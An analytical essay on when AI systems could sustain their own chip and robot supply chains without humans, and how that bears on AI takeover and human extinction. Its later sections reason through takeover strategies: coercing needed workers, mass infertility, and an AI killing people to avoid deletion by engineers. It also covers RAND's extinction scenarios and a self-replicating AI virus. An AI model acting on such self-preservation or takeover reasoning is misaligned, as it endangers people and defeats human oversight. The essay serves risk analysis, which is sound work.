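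A much bigger omission is that factories, robots and power plants wear out too. The model treats $p$ as constant, but $p$ depends on them. Let it start at 30%, three times the failure rate, and let the chip factories lose capacity at a rate of 10% a year because no machine can rebuild them. The number of chips is then

$$N(t) = N_0(1 + 0.3t)e^{-0.1t}.$$

The population rises by about half over the first seven years, returns to its starting size after about nineteen, and keeps falling. Self-sufficiency therefore requires $p$ to stay above $f$, not just to exceed it on the day the humans die. For that, the machines must replace the factories and the equipment that builds the factories, as well as themselves.

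Binder deals with this problem by including the whole economy in his calculation. He uses United States government tables for 2017 that show what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment and buildings each industry holds. He then applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy that makes all its own inputs can grow. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year with no new technology. Allowing for the time it takes to build things, the doubling time is still well under two years.

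At that speed, a chip failure rate of 10% would hardly matter. If Binder is roughly right, self-sufficiency depends more on whether machines can do every necessary task than on how quickly parts fail. His calculation doesn't show whether they can, because he assumes AI that does human work competently and at a competitive cost. A population of machines that could barely do the work would grow much more slowly, if at all.

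Binder argues that a few missing tasks would make little difference to growth. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, since everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one. But if all the humans died and the missing task was, say, repairing lithography machines, $p$ would fall to zero as the machines broke down. An economy could therefore be doubling every year, with robots doing 95% of the work, and still fail Cotra's test.

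### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three stages of automation for any sector by what would happen to the sector's output if the humans left.

*Adequacy* is the point at which machines can manage without humans, if only just. Output may collapse, but not to zero. Farming hasn't reached this point, because if people stopped farming, the tractors would stand still and output would fall by 100%. Taking away the tractors and other machines would also be disastrous, and she guesses yields would fall by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because farmers and machines make each other more productive.

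A sector reaches *parity* when losing its AI systems would slow it down more than losing its humans. People might still be better at many important tasks, and losing them would still slow the sector down. The comparison counts only AI systems. If it counted all machinery, chip-making would reach parity almost as soon as it was adequate, because nobody can make a modern chip by hand.

AI systems reach *supremacy* when removing the humans would raise output. Cotra's example is chess, where a human partner no longer adds anything to a computer's play. Buterin used the same example in defining superintelligence, which he says begins when humans in the loop no longer contribute to productivity.

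Cotra applies the stages to both AI research and AI production, which covers everything from chips and chip factories to power plants. AI systems could reach supremacy in research and design their own successors while people still made all the chips, which would leave the systems completely dependent on us. But she expects research to help with production, because better AI systems should need much less data to learn physical skills such as operating robots, mining and making semiconductors.

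Barely self-sufficient AI is near the lower end of the production scale, slightly above adequacy. Adequacy requires only that the production rate $p$ be greater than zero, while self-sufficiency requires that $p$ stay above the failure rate $f$. Suppose that humans and machines together make 50 new chips a year for every 100 in use, and 10 of those 100 fail. If removing the humans cut production by 98%, the machines would make one chip a year for every 10 that failed. That would be adequate, but the population would slowly die out. If removing them cut production by 75%, the machines would make 12.5 chips for every 10 that failed, so the population would grow slightly despite losing most of its production.

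Whether such a population had also reached parity would depend on how much production would fall without the AI systems. Cotra describes supremacy in production as "well past the point of barely self-sufficient AI". She thinks that by then humans would be worse than useless for achieving any physical outcome, such as mining ore or launching something into space. She also thinks every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

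### How many humans, and what they would need to know

AI systems might need only a few people well before they need none. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which discusses machine-run industry in space, argues that dependence on resources humans control is a matter of degree, isn't permanent, and can decline as machines make more of what they use. Designs for self-replicating machines already allow for partial dependence. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* describes a plan by the engineer Alex Ellery in which lunar machines would make many of their own metal parts but initially receive electronics, motors and sensors from Earth. These supplies are called "vitamins" because the machines need them but can't make them. An AI population that built its own robots and buildings but relied on people for chips would be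 similarly dependent.

Cotra suggests measuring partial dependence by how many humans an AI population still needs and how much those humans have to know. The second measure matters because AI systems might have all the knowledge and need humans only for physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a stage like this on the way to full automation, in which AI systems design robots and manage the human workers who build them. In a later stage, the industrial base keeps growing over many doublings without human labour limiting it.

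In their conversation, Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that a thousand unskilled people could sustain by following instructions through earpieces. Lee thought it would take far more people, probably tens of millions, because the work is spread across so many places. A robot might do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, but someone would have to be there for the remaining 1%, and someone else would have to be wherever a cable ran through a crawl space. He also thought that if a thousand people were enough, the AI systems could replace them with unreliable robots that were constantly repaired or replaced.

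Cotra imagined a workforce of millions, nearly all of them robots, with humans doing odd jobs. Lee's argument seems strong if a thousand people were spread across today's supply chain. It is weaker if AI systems could redesign the chain to concentrate the awkward jobs in a few places, or fly workers to wherever something had broken.

The two measures can diverge, which affects who has leverage. A thousand engineers who alone understood how to keep the chip factories running could bring the AI population down by refusing to work, while a million labourers who merely followed instructions would be much easier to replace one at a time, though a general strike would still do damage. Cotra thinks the exact number of people needed matters a great deal for takeover scenarios. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, AI systems could plausibly find enough people to coerce, or enough who would help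 willingly.

But counting only the workers would understate how much the AI systems depend on people. A thousand workers need food and medicine, and after forty years or so somebody has to replace them. If the AI systems couldn't provide for the workers and their children, the systems would also depend on the people who could.

### When nobody is sure

During the ambiguous period that Cotra expects, it would be hard to find out whether the last few humans were replaceable, because nobody would have much reason to try working without them. Cotra makes this point about AI research. Tens of thousands of AI agents writing terrible code might advance the field slightly over some years with no human help, but no company would hand over its research as soon as the agents could barely do it. Similarly, a chip factory's owners would keep its engineers as long as the engineers made it more productive,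 which could be long after machines were able to run it poorly without them.

A trial could only partly show whether a population of AI systems was self-sufficient. A company could send everyone home from one factory for a month and see whether production continued. That would reveal faults that occur every week, but not those that occur every ten years. A factory with two years' worth of spare pumps would pass even if no robot could make a pump. People elsewhere would also still be running the mines and the power grid during the trial. A full test would require everyone everywhere to stop working at the same time, for years.

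Employment figures could mislead in the opposite direction, by making AI look more dependent on people than it is. People may keep jobs that machines could do, because human labor is cheap or because a regulator requires a human operator. Binder thinks the early years of a robot boom might even draw more people into factories, because investors would want robots and automated plants faster than the existing machines could build them.

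It is hard to judge what AI systems could learn to do after humans were gone, more so than any other part of the question. In the model with $f = 10\%$, a population that made no chips for ten years would have 37% of its original stock left, and it could salvage parts from machines that people no longer used. Ten years might be long enough to work out how to restart a chip factory. But this assumes that the electricity stays on, and a grid without maintenance could fail long before most of the chips did. Whether such a population was self-sufficient on the day the humans died therefore depends on what it would go on to invent.

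Better records would narrow the uncertainty. Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI production stack, showing what humans and robots do at each step, and to track how many humans it needs over time. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* does something similar for research. It divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI systems automate each one. A map of production would at least show which jobs people still do. Someone would still have to work out whether a machine could learn each of those jobs, and how long the rest of the stack could go without that work in the meantime.

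## How far are AI systems from doing without humans?

Nobody has mapped the whole AI production stack, so forecasts of self-sufficiency depend mostly on judgement, and well-informed people can disagree by decades. Cotra and Lee gave most of the figures below in their 2026 conversation. The five-year estimate comes from Cotra's original post on Planned Obsolescence.

| A self-sufficient AI population exists | Cotra | Lee |
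|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | Possible | No figure |
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | "Pretty unlikely" |
| Within 20 years | No figure | Under 10% |
| Median | About 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10–20% |

Under Cotra's forecast, if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep growing and evolving for centuries. She assumes that companies will automate physical work at the same time as software, and that AI will become much more intelligent in general.

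Lee bases his scepticism on years of writing about robots. Six years before the conversation, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He can't say exactly why, though he suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profit margins all contributed. This is only weak evidence about robots that could do any job, because the money to be made from delivering lunch is limited.

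### Dates for the six milestones

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecasts when AI will reach adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI research and in AI production. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) cites her median dates for the two parity milestones. In her post, she describes the spacing of the other four.

| | AI research | AI production |
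|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years, if it hasn't happened already | After research supremacy, as companies deploy AI widely and build enough robots |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid 2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of research parity | After production parity, by further deployment |

Cotra's 2032 date seems bolder than the "10-year 50% forecast" she gave Lee, which suggests even odds around 2036. Production can reach parity only if machines can already produce something without people. Otherwise removing the humans would stop all output, and removing the AI systems could not be worse than that. So an AI population at production parity is probably self-sufficient or close to it. Cotra may think that a population could reach parity and still be unable to replace its worn-out parts, or the numbers may be rough.

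Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post, puts research parity in early 2031 and production parity in late 2034. His production milestone is harder to reach than Cotra's because it also covers everything involved in winning a war.

He warns that subtracting one median from another overstates how long the second step usually takes. Suppose two events must happen one after the other, each with a median wait of three years. If the waits are independent and neither event becomes more or less likely as time passes, the median for the whole process is about 7.3 years rather than six, because a long delay in either step makes the total long. Subtracting the first median from the total would give 4.3 years for the second step instead of three. So Cotra's typical gap between research parity and production parity could be shorter than the two and a half years between her dates.

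Some forecasts of when AI will automate research have since moved earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sees a substantial chance, though under 50%, that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. That would bring self-sufficiency much closer only if better AI also sped up the physical work.

### Do robots lack good bodies or good minds?

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. But most of these robots can do little useful work, and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

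Cotra thinks robots' minds are a bigger problem than their bodies, as she believes was the case for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee puts more weight on their bodies, especially their hands. Robots can dance fairly easily, though people find it hard, but picking up something fragile requires exactly the right amount of force. Collier, the moderator, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors that could record what a human hand feels, so they don't have the data to train robots. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, much as some self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for the limits of cameras.

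Denain and Rivière's evidence gives some support to both sides. Each hand of Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints, which suggests that good hands are complicated to build. But the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, and warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity. So better software could probably make robots useful in many workplaces before they have hands like ours. To be self-sufficient, AI systems would also need robots that can do the awkward repairs that companies can leave to people.

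Cotra asks whether somebody could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is mainly cost, which might fall as companies make more hands. If nobody could build one at any price, better AI would not be enough unless it designed the missing hardware. Lee sees another solution, redesigning the world's machines with bigger knobs so that cheap robots with poor hands could operate them.

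### Enough robots, and robots that last

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Part of this estimate can be checked against the work of Denain and Rivière, who ask what would happen if demand for robots suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027, for instance because robots had become able to do most manual work.

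To make more humanoid robots, companies would need factories, which take six to nine months to build in China with an unlimited budget and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can be quicker. Companies would also need more high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. Current output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer went into robots. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

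If production reached 10 million a year and then kept doubling every year, companies would have built another 100 million robots by the end of 2033, six years after demand took off. If it grew by 40% a year instead, this would take until mid-2035. Lee's range therefore looks a little slow for 100 million robots but not unreasonable, and a billion would take longer. Denain and Rivière's estimates could be too low if AI is as capable as Cotra expects, because they assume that ordinary human engineers run the expansion and mostly leave out robots that build robots.

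Manufacturing time explains only part of the disagreement. Lee's median is 50 years, so even if production takes 20 years, about 30 remain for developing good enough robots and handing over the last human tasks.

The number of robots at work also depends on how long they last. If companies build $P$ robots a year and each lasts $L$ years, the number in use levels off at

$$N = P \times L.$$

Producing 10 million robots a year would sustain a workforce of 50 million if each robot lasted five years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week.

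Companies would repair most robots rather than scrap them, but repairs take labour too. Suppose a robot needs 10 hours of another robot's time for every 50 hours it works. A fifth of all robot labour would then go into repairs. If it needed 50 hours, the robots would have no time for anything else. Lee imagines a robot that must return to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. We can't answer his point with figures on annual output, since we can learn little about how long a robot would last in a mine from one bought for a marketing display.

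### Unwritten know-how in chip factories

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. This is because, he argues, thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

Cotra has two replies. Companies could train AI systems on this know-how beforehand, because automating the specialists' work would be profitable. The systems might also become good enough at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

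The first reply is stronger if AI systems already run the factories when the humans die, since they would then have the know-how. Lee's thought experiment applies better to a world where people still do that work, and the systems would have to learn it while their hardware wore out. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year and restarting production took 20 years, about 12% of the chips would be left by then.

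Trial and error also works best when mistakes waste little time or material. Redwood Research reports that in early 2026, Greenblatt found AI systems could complete what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. They could write tests, see what failed and keep fixing it. They did worse when checking results took a lot of resources or the work required good judgement. A failed experiment on a chip-making machine can waste time and materials, so success with software may not carry over to chip-making.

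Lee also doubts that automating the remaining factory jobs would be very profitable. He expects factories have already automated most routine tasks, and that the remaining workers are there to fix unusual problems. If replacing them didn't make a factory much faster, its owner would mainly save their salaries. Collier pointed out that a shortage of trained workers seems to hold back new factories in the United States. Cotra agreed that the larger gain would come from building more factories, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply.

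Lee accepted that more factories would be profitable, but he suspected the hard part was transferring the specialists' knowledge. He said he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. Cotra wanted somebody to find out how automated TSMC's factories are. Profit gives companies a good reason to try to capture this knowledge, but it doesn't show how soon they will succeed.

### The last 1% of the work

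Even where automation is profitable, companies may have little reason to automate a job completely. Lee expects them to use specialised robots for 95% to 99% of the work and hire people for the rest. A robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid, and a person can bring it a box of parts.

Robot sales partly fit this picture. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies built about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, far outnumbering humanoids. But production of arms was doubling only about every eight years, so they are spreading through factories much more slowly than Cotra's forecast requires.

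Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks, much as training on a very wide range of text taught language models coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Google DeepMind showed progress in this direction in 2025 with robots that coped with slight changes in their surroundings. Cotra says she would forecast a later date for this route if the technology stagnated over the next few years.

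Lee considers the number of humanoid robots the most informative sign. If specialised robots improved quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. A rapid increase in humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest that he was wrong. Cotra would also count progress by specialised robots, as long as they took over more of the stack. That progress would still leave the final tasks uncertain, because going from 95% to 99% automation doesn't show that 100% is near.

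### How fast an automated industrial base could grow

If robots could do all the work, their numbers might grow very quickly. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note for the organisation Forethought, describes three stages in which AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally very small machines build things almost atom by atom.

*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Individual workers would become about twice as productive, better-run organisations would triple output, and the number of manual workers would double. Together these multiply output by 12, which is rounded to 10. In this stage, AI systems would depend on more human workers than before, even as the economy grew rapidly.

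In the second stage, robots and their factories could double about once a year using existing physical technology. This is close to Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy. At that rate, 100,000 robots would become 10 million in under seven years, so starting with few robots would not delay self-sufficiency for long.

But both estimates take it for granted that AI can do the work, so Lee could accept them and keep his 50-year median.

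### Routes that bypass humanoid robots

Cotra thinks AI systems might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct laboratory research by people and robots to design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to argue that this is very unlikely. Davidson and Hadshar put such technology in their last stage, after robot factories, whereas Cotra thinks it could come first.

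In a comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader imagines engineered organisms that multiply like fruit flies, merge into larger biological robots and then build ordinary mines and factories. Fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days, and metamorphosis rearranges living tissue into a new form. Flies show that rapid self-copying is physically possible without a worldwide supply chain, but not that anyone could design an organism that maintains a power station.

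Lee doesn't rule this route out, and he thinks sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but he expects it might take decades to develop. He notes that aeroplanes surpass birds in some ways, yet engineers are nowhere close to building an artificial bird that is as energy-efficient as a real one and can land on a branch. He and Cotra disagree about how quickly an intelligence far beyond ours could invent radically new technology, a question that can't be answered from robot production figures.

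Greenblatt says in a comment under *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that his production milestone requires either lots of robots or "crazy novel tech". He adds that his views could change considerably, because people have done little serious analysis of how industry would grow.

### Why self-copying software is a much weaker test

Researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere have built a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to break into computers. It then runs the models on those computers' chips to work out how to infect more. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, calls the virus "self-sufficient", but he means something very different from Cotra.

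A test of self-replication checks whether an AI system can get into another computer, install a copy of itself and start it running. People have already made that computer, and they continue to power and repair it. If the number of computers running a virus doubled every hour, the virus could spread from one computer to a million in 20 hours without anyone making a new chip. It would stop spreading once it had infected every computer it could reach.

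A program could pass a replication test decades before AI systems could do without humans. Conversely, robots could run every mine and chip factory with the owners' permission, even if none of the AI systems involved could break into a computer. Replication tests help judge whether people could find and shut down a rogue program, which is a question about loss of control.

### How many people AI needs today

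Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. Lee didn't dispute this, but neither gave a calculation. The guess is separate from Lee's estimate that a future society run by AI would need tens of millions of human workers.

The number of people AI systems need depends on what those people are sustaining. Keeping existing chips running for a month takes far fewer people than replacing them for decades, and increasing the number of chips takes even more. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires growth, so counting only data-centre technicians and power workers would miss most of the people needed.

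It would also have to decide how to count people who only partly work for AI. Suppose a mine employs 500 people and sells 2% of its quartz to chip makers. Counting workers by share of output gives 10. But if the mine can't operate with fewer than 50, AI needs 50 of them. The same problem arises with ports, power grids and roads, which is why Collier found it hard to separate the AI production stack from the rest of the economy.

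Cotra asks how many humans could die today without affecting AI systems. The answer depends on which humans die and who could replace them. The deaths of a million people chosen at random might leave enough specialists in every factory, but the deaths of a few thousand particular specialists might stop chip production. A useful count would therefore list the skills needed at each step, how many people have them, and how long it would take to train others.

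Tracking the total amount of human work over time could still mislead. Suppose people do 5% of the work in the stack, and their share falls to 1% while total work grows tenfold. Human work would double, although each AI system would depend on much less of it.

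## What counts as human extinction, and must AI be self-sufficient to cause it?

Cotra connects self-sufficiency with extinction because AI systems that still need people to mine quartz and repair chip factories would shut themselves down by killing everyone. How well this connection holds depends partly on what "extinction" means.

In public debate, "doom" often covers both human extinction and other catastrophes. People who work on AI compare their "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some of them mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

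Torres (2025) argues in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that "human extinction" has several meanings, and that these can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best. The philosopher Finneron-Burns observes in *'Humanity'* that her colleagues also use "humanity" in many ways, without clear agreement.

### Who has to be gone

Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, so a single survivor is enough to prevent it. Oddly, this means that if only 200 people remained, all too old to have children, the species would not be extinct for another few decades, even though it had no ordinary way to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the loss of ordinary reproduction and extinction as separate events because concluding that the first will lead to the second requires assumptions about biology and technology.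 For instance, somebody might have stored frozen embryos and know how to bring them to birth without a mother.

Torres makes a related distinction between going extinct, which is roughly a process that people live through, and being extinct, which is the state of the world afterwards. Torres also thinks that a catastrophe that causes extinction differs in kind, not just in degree, from one that doesn't. On that view, a disaster with a few thousand survivors shouldn't count as extinction, even though almost everyone has died.

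Some definitions of extinction also depend on whether anything takes our place. Torres (Salon, 2023) distinguishes *terminal extinction*, in which our species dies out forever, from *final extinction*, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. In *normative extinction*, there are successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that someone might require of them, such as consciousness.

Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI population as "our silicon descendants". If AI systems really were our successors and killed everyone, they would cause terminal extinction, but they would cause final extinction only if they later broke down. Self-sufficiency would therefore make final extinction *less* likely, which is the opposite of the connection Cotra has in mind. Her argument and the extinction criterion both concern the death of all humans, whatever comes after them.

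### Greenblatt's definition

Ryan Greenblatt needed a more careful definition because he was estimating how often a takeover would lead to extinction. In the footnotes to his notes for Redwood Research, he counts it as extinction if every human in the universe is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

The 300-year limit leaves room for slow deaths. Suppose that AI systems made everyone infertile. The last people would die of old age a little over a century later, so this would count. Now suppose that life under AI rule merely puts people off having children, and each generation is half the size of the one before. With 30 years to a generation, the population after 300 years would be

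$$8 \text{ billion} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 8 \text{ million}.$$

At that rate, the population would take about 1,000 years to fall to one person. Greenblatt's definition excludes this case, although the outcome is the same.

The requirement about cause is harder to apply. If an asteroid killed everyone a century after a takeover, and would have done so anyway, the takeover would not have caused the extinction. If AI systems killed all but a few thousand people and a long drought then killed the rest, most people would probably blame the takeover, because a larger population would have survived the drought. Greenblatt doesn't specify how large a part AI must play in causing the extinction.

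His definition also applies only after a takeover, since he was asking about that case. If human commanders killed everyone in a war fought with AI weapons, his definition would not include it. The extinction criterion is wider because it requires only that AI caused the deaths, though people could still disagree about whether AI or the commanders caused them.

Greenblatt defines death in an unusual way too. If an AI uploads people, by scanning their brains and running digital versions of them, he counts them as dead unless they consent or would be fine with it on reflection. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent in a way they would consider as bad as death, or turns them into extremely different people. His example, which he thinks is unlikely, is an AI that rewires everyone's brains so that they strongly approve of it.

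This makes his definition narrower than the biological one in some cases and wider in others. If all 8 billion people happily uploaded themselves and their bodies died, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct by Sienicki and Sienicki's definition but not by Greenblatt's. If an AI rewired everyone's brain, Greenblatt would say that humanity was extinct even though 8 billion people would still be walking around.

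He makes a further exception for people who make an informed choice to stop existing or become very inhuman beings. He also sets aside cases where an AI later simulates or creates humans with no real connection to anyone alive now.

A lot depends here on consent. An AI that could persuade people of almost anything could probably get everyone to agree to be uploaded. Greenblatt's test of what they would think on reflection is meant for cases like this, but it would be very hard to apply, especially if the AI controlled what people knew. These cases matter little to whether AI must be self-sufficient before it can cause extinction, so for that question we can mostly take extinction to mean that every human has died in the ordinary way.

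### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team counted only the death of every human as extinction, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

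The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. One convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, but failing to find one would not prove it, since there could be other methods the team hadn't considered.

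Nuclear war was judged the least likely to kill everyone. Vermeer says that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to target everyone or to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Diseases worried the team more. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,000. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team thought somebody could probably design an even deadlier combination of diseases. The main difficulty would be reaching communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening.

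Vermeer doesn't think ordinary climate change could cause extinction, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move as far as the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer writes in his article that the team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. RAND's report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length, differs slightly in tone. In the report, the team say they could not determine whether the disease scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. They call deliberate heating "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, but add that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

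The team also considered what would happen if an attacker combined several methods. Each method would have to achieve less, and a small group of survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Still, the team concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless a person or an AI was deliberately trying to cause it and could overcome major obstacles.

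They listed four things that an AI would need:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
4. the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any of the four would fail.

The fourth requirement sounds like self-sufficiency, but the team included it for a different reason. In a pandemic, the people who maintain power stations and data centres would die along with everyone else, and the AI would still have to find and kill the isolated survivors. The team thought that, with today's infrastructure, the AI's equipment would almost certainly shut down before it could finish.

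This requirement is much weaker than Cotra's. The AI would have to keep running only until the last survivors were dead, which might take months or years, and it might never need to make a new chip. The requirement may not apply to every method. The three minimum capabilities that The Sociable lists for the heating scenario don't include operating without people. That makes sense, since gases already in the atmosphere would keep warming the planet after every computer had stopped. Vermeer, however, writes as if an AI would need follow-up actions whichever method it used.

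In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND gave no reason why a very advanced AI would limit itself to these three fields. One reader answered that the Observatory hadn't named a method that RAND had missed, and that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools. Both are fair points. RAND's results don't rule out unknown methods, but it is hard to know how much weight to give a method nobody can describe.

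The Observatory's stronger objection is that an AI could take control first and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory concludes that killing about 0.01% of a population can be enough to take control of it.

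The 0.01% figure is weak evidence about AI, because the Germans also had an army in the country. But whether an AI takes over before it attempts extinction matters a great deal. RAND's team assumed people would be free to notice an attack and hide from it. An AI that already ruled the world could prevent them from hiding, or wait. It would also have time to build machines to replace its human workers, so extinction might become much easier but still not happen before the AI became self-sufficient.

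### Cotra's argument in steps

While RAND's team asked what an AI would need in order to finish killing everyone, Cotra's argument concerns why it would hold back from starting. In her post on Planned Obsolescence, she says that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they wiped out every last person, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". We can set out the argument like this:

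1. The AI systems want to keep existing, or have aims they can achieve only if they keep existing.
2. Until they are self-sufficient, they will stop running if every human dies.
3. They know this, and they can tell whether they are self-sufficient yet.
4. Therefore, they will not deliberately kill every human until they are self-sufficient.

The first premise doesn't require an AI to fear death. An AI that wants to prove theorems for the next million years has a reason to stay switched on, and most other large, long-term aims would give it a similar reason.

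The second premise is almost true by definition, but Cotra's definition requires growth, and an AI population could survive our deaths by only replacing its worn-out chips. An AI that aimed only to stay at its current size could therefore kill everyone slightly before it met her definition. This probably matters little in practice, since machines that could maintain an entire chip industry could probably expand it too.

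The third premise is less certain because AI systems, like anyone else, would have trouble finding out whether they still needed people.

Even if all three premises are true, AI systems would have a reason to keep only as many people alive as they need. The argument is therefore a much stronger reason to expect the species to survive than to expect any given person to. Lee guesses that a society run by AI would still need tens of millions of human workers. If it needed 40 million, or 0.5% of humanity, AI systems could kill the other 99.5% without losing a worker. They would have to keep more people than that in practice, because workers need farmers and doctors, and a society in chaos might not keep the power on.

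It also allows AI systems to doom humanity long before they are self-sufficient, as long as the last deaths come later. For example, they could make everyone infertile. People already alive could go on working for decades, and the systems could use that time to automate the remaining jobs. The systems would need to be self-sufficient by the time the last useful workers retired, perhaps 60 years after they made everyone infertile. People would soon notice that there were no babies and might try to shut the systems down, so this plan would work much better for AI systems that had already taken control.

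### AI that doesn't mind ending

Some AI systems might have goals that don't require them to keep running indefinitely. If a system's only goal was that no humans should exist, human extinction would fully achieve it, even if the system broke down the next day. A system whose goals covered only the next few hours might also have no reason to keep running after that.

The first premise is false for these systems, so Cotra's argument doesn't apply to them, but RAND's practical obstacle still does. A system trying to kill every human must keep running until the last person is dead, unless it has found a method that can finish without it. If it already controlled the world, it might get people to maintain it until almost everyone was dead.

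Some other AI systems would probably oppose such a system too. Any that wanted to continue existing and still depended on people would have a strong reason to stop it, but they could do so only if they found out in time and were powerful enough. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience would make an AI less likely to attempt a takeover, because it would care less about having power later and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

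### AI that gets it wrong, or takes a gamble

An AI that wants to survive might kill everyone in the mistaken belief that it could do without us. For example, it might have watched robots run every chip factory for a year without learning that nobody had automated a repair needed once a decade. When a machine later needed that repair, no one would be left to do it.

A careful AI would allow for this. Let $q$ be the probability, as the AI sees it, that it could survive without humans, and let $s$ be its probability of surviving if it leaves them alive. If survival is all it cares about, and these are its only two options, it will kill everyone only if

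$$q > s.$$

When people pose little danger to the AI, $s$ might be 99%, and the AI would have to be almost certain that it was self-sufficient for killing everyone to improve its chances of survival. But if engineers were about to delete it and $s$ were 10%, killing everyone would improve its chances even if $q$ were only 20%. The AI could therefore reason correctly, kill everyone and still most likely die too.

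An AI in that position is unlikely to be able to kill 8 billion people before the engineers act. If it could, it could probably also threaten people, or take over and keep the workers it needed. Taking over would usually be better for its survival than killing everyone or making threats. Cotra's argument is therefore strongest for AI systems that are secure and have plenty of time, and weakest for systems that expect to lose everything if they wait.

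### Accidents

A motive for self-preservation can't prevent an accident that the AI doesn't foresee. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a badly specified goal could cause such an accident. An AI that helped run a laboratory might cause the release of a dangerous pathogen while pursuing something else.

RAND's team disagree that this could lead all the way to extinction in the scenarios they studied. Nobody would direct an accidental disease towards the last islands and research stations. Sienicki and Sienicki partly agree. They say a complete account has to explain why people failed to intervene, adapt and survive, and that evidence of serious harm doesn't show that everyone would die.

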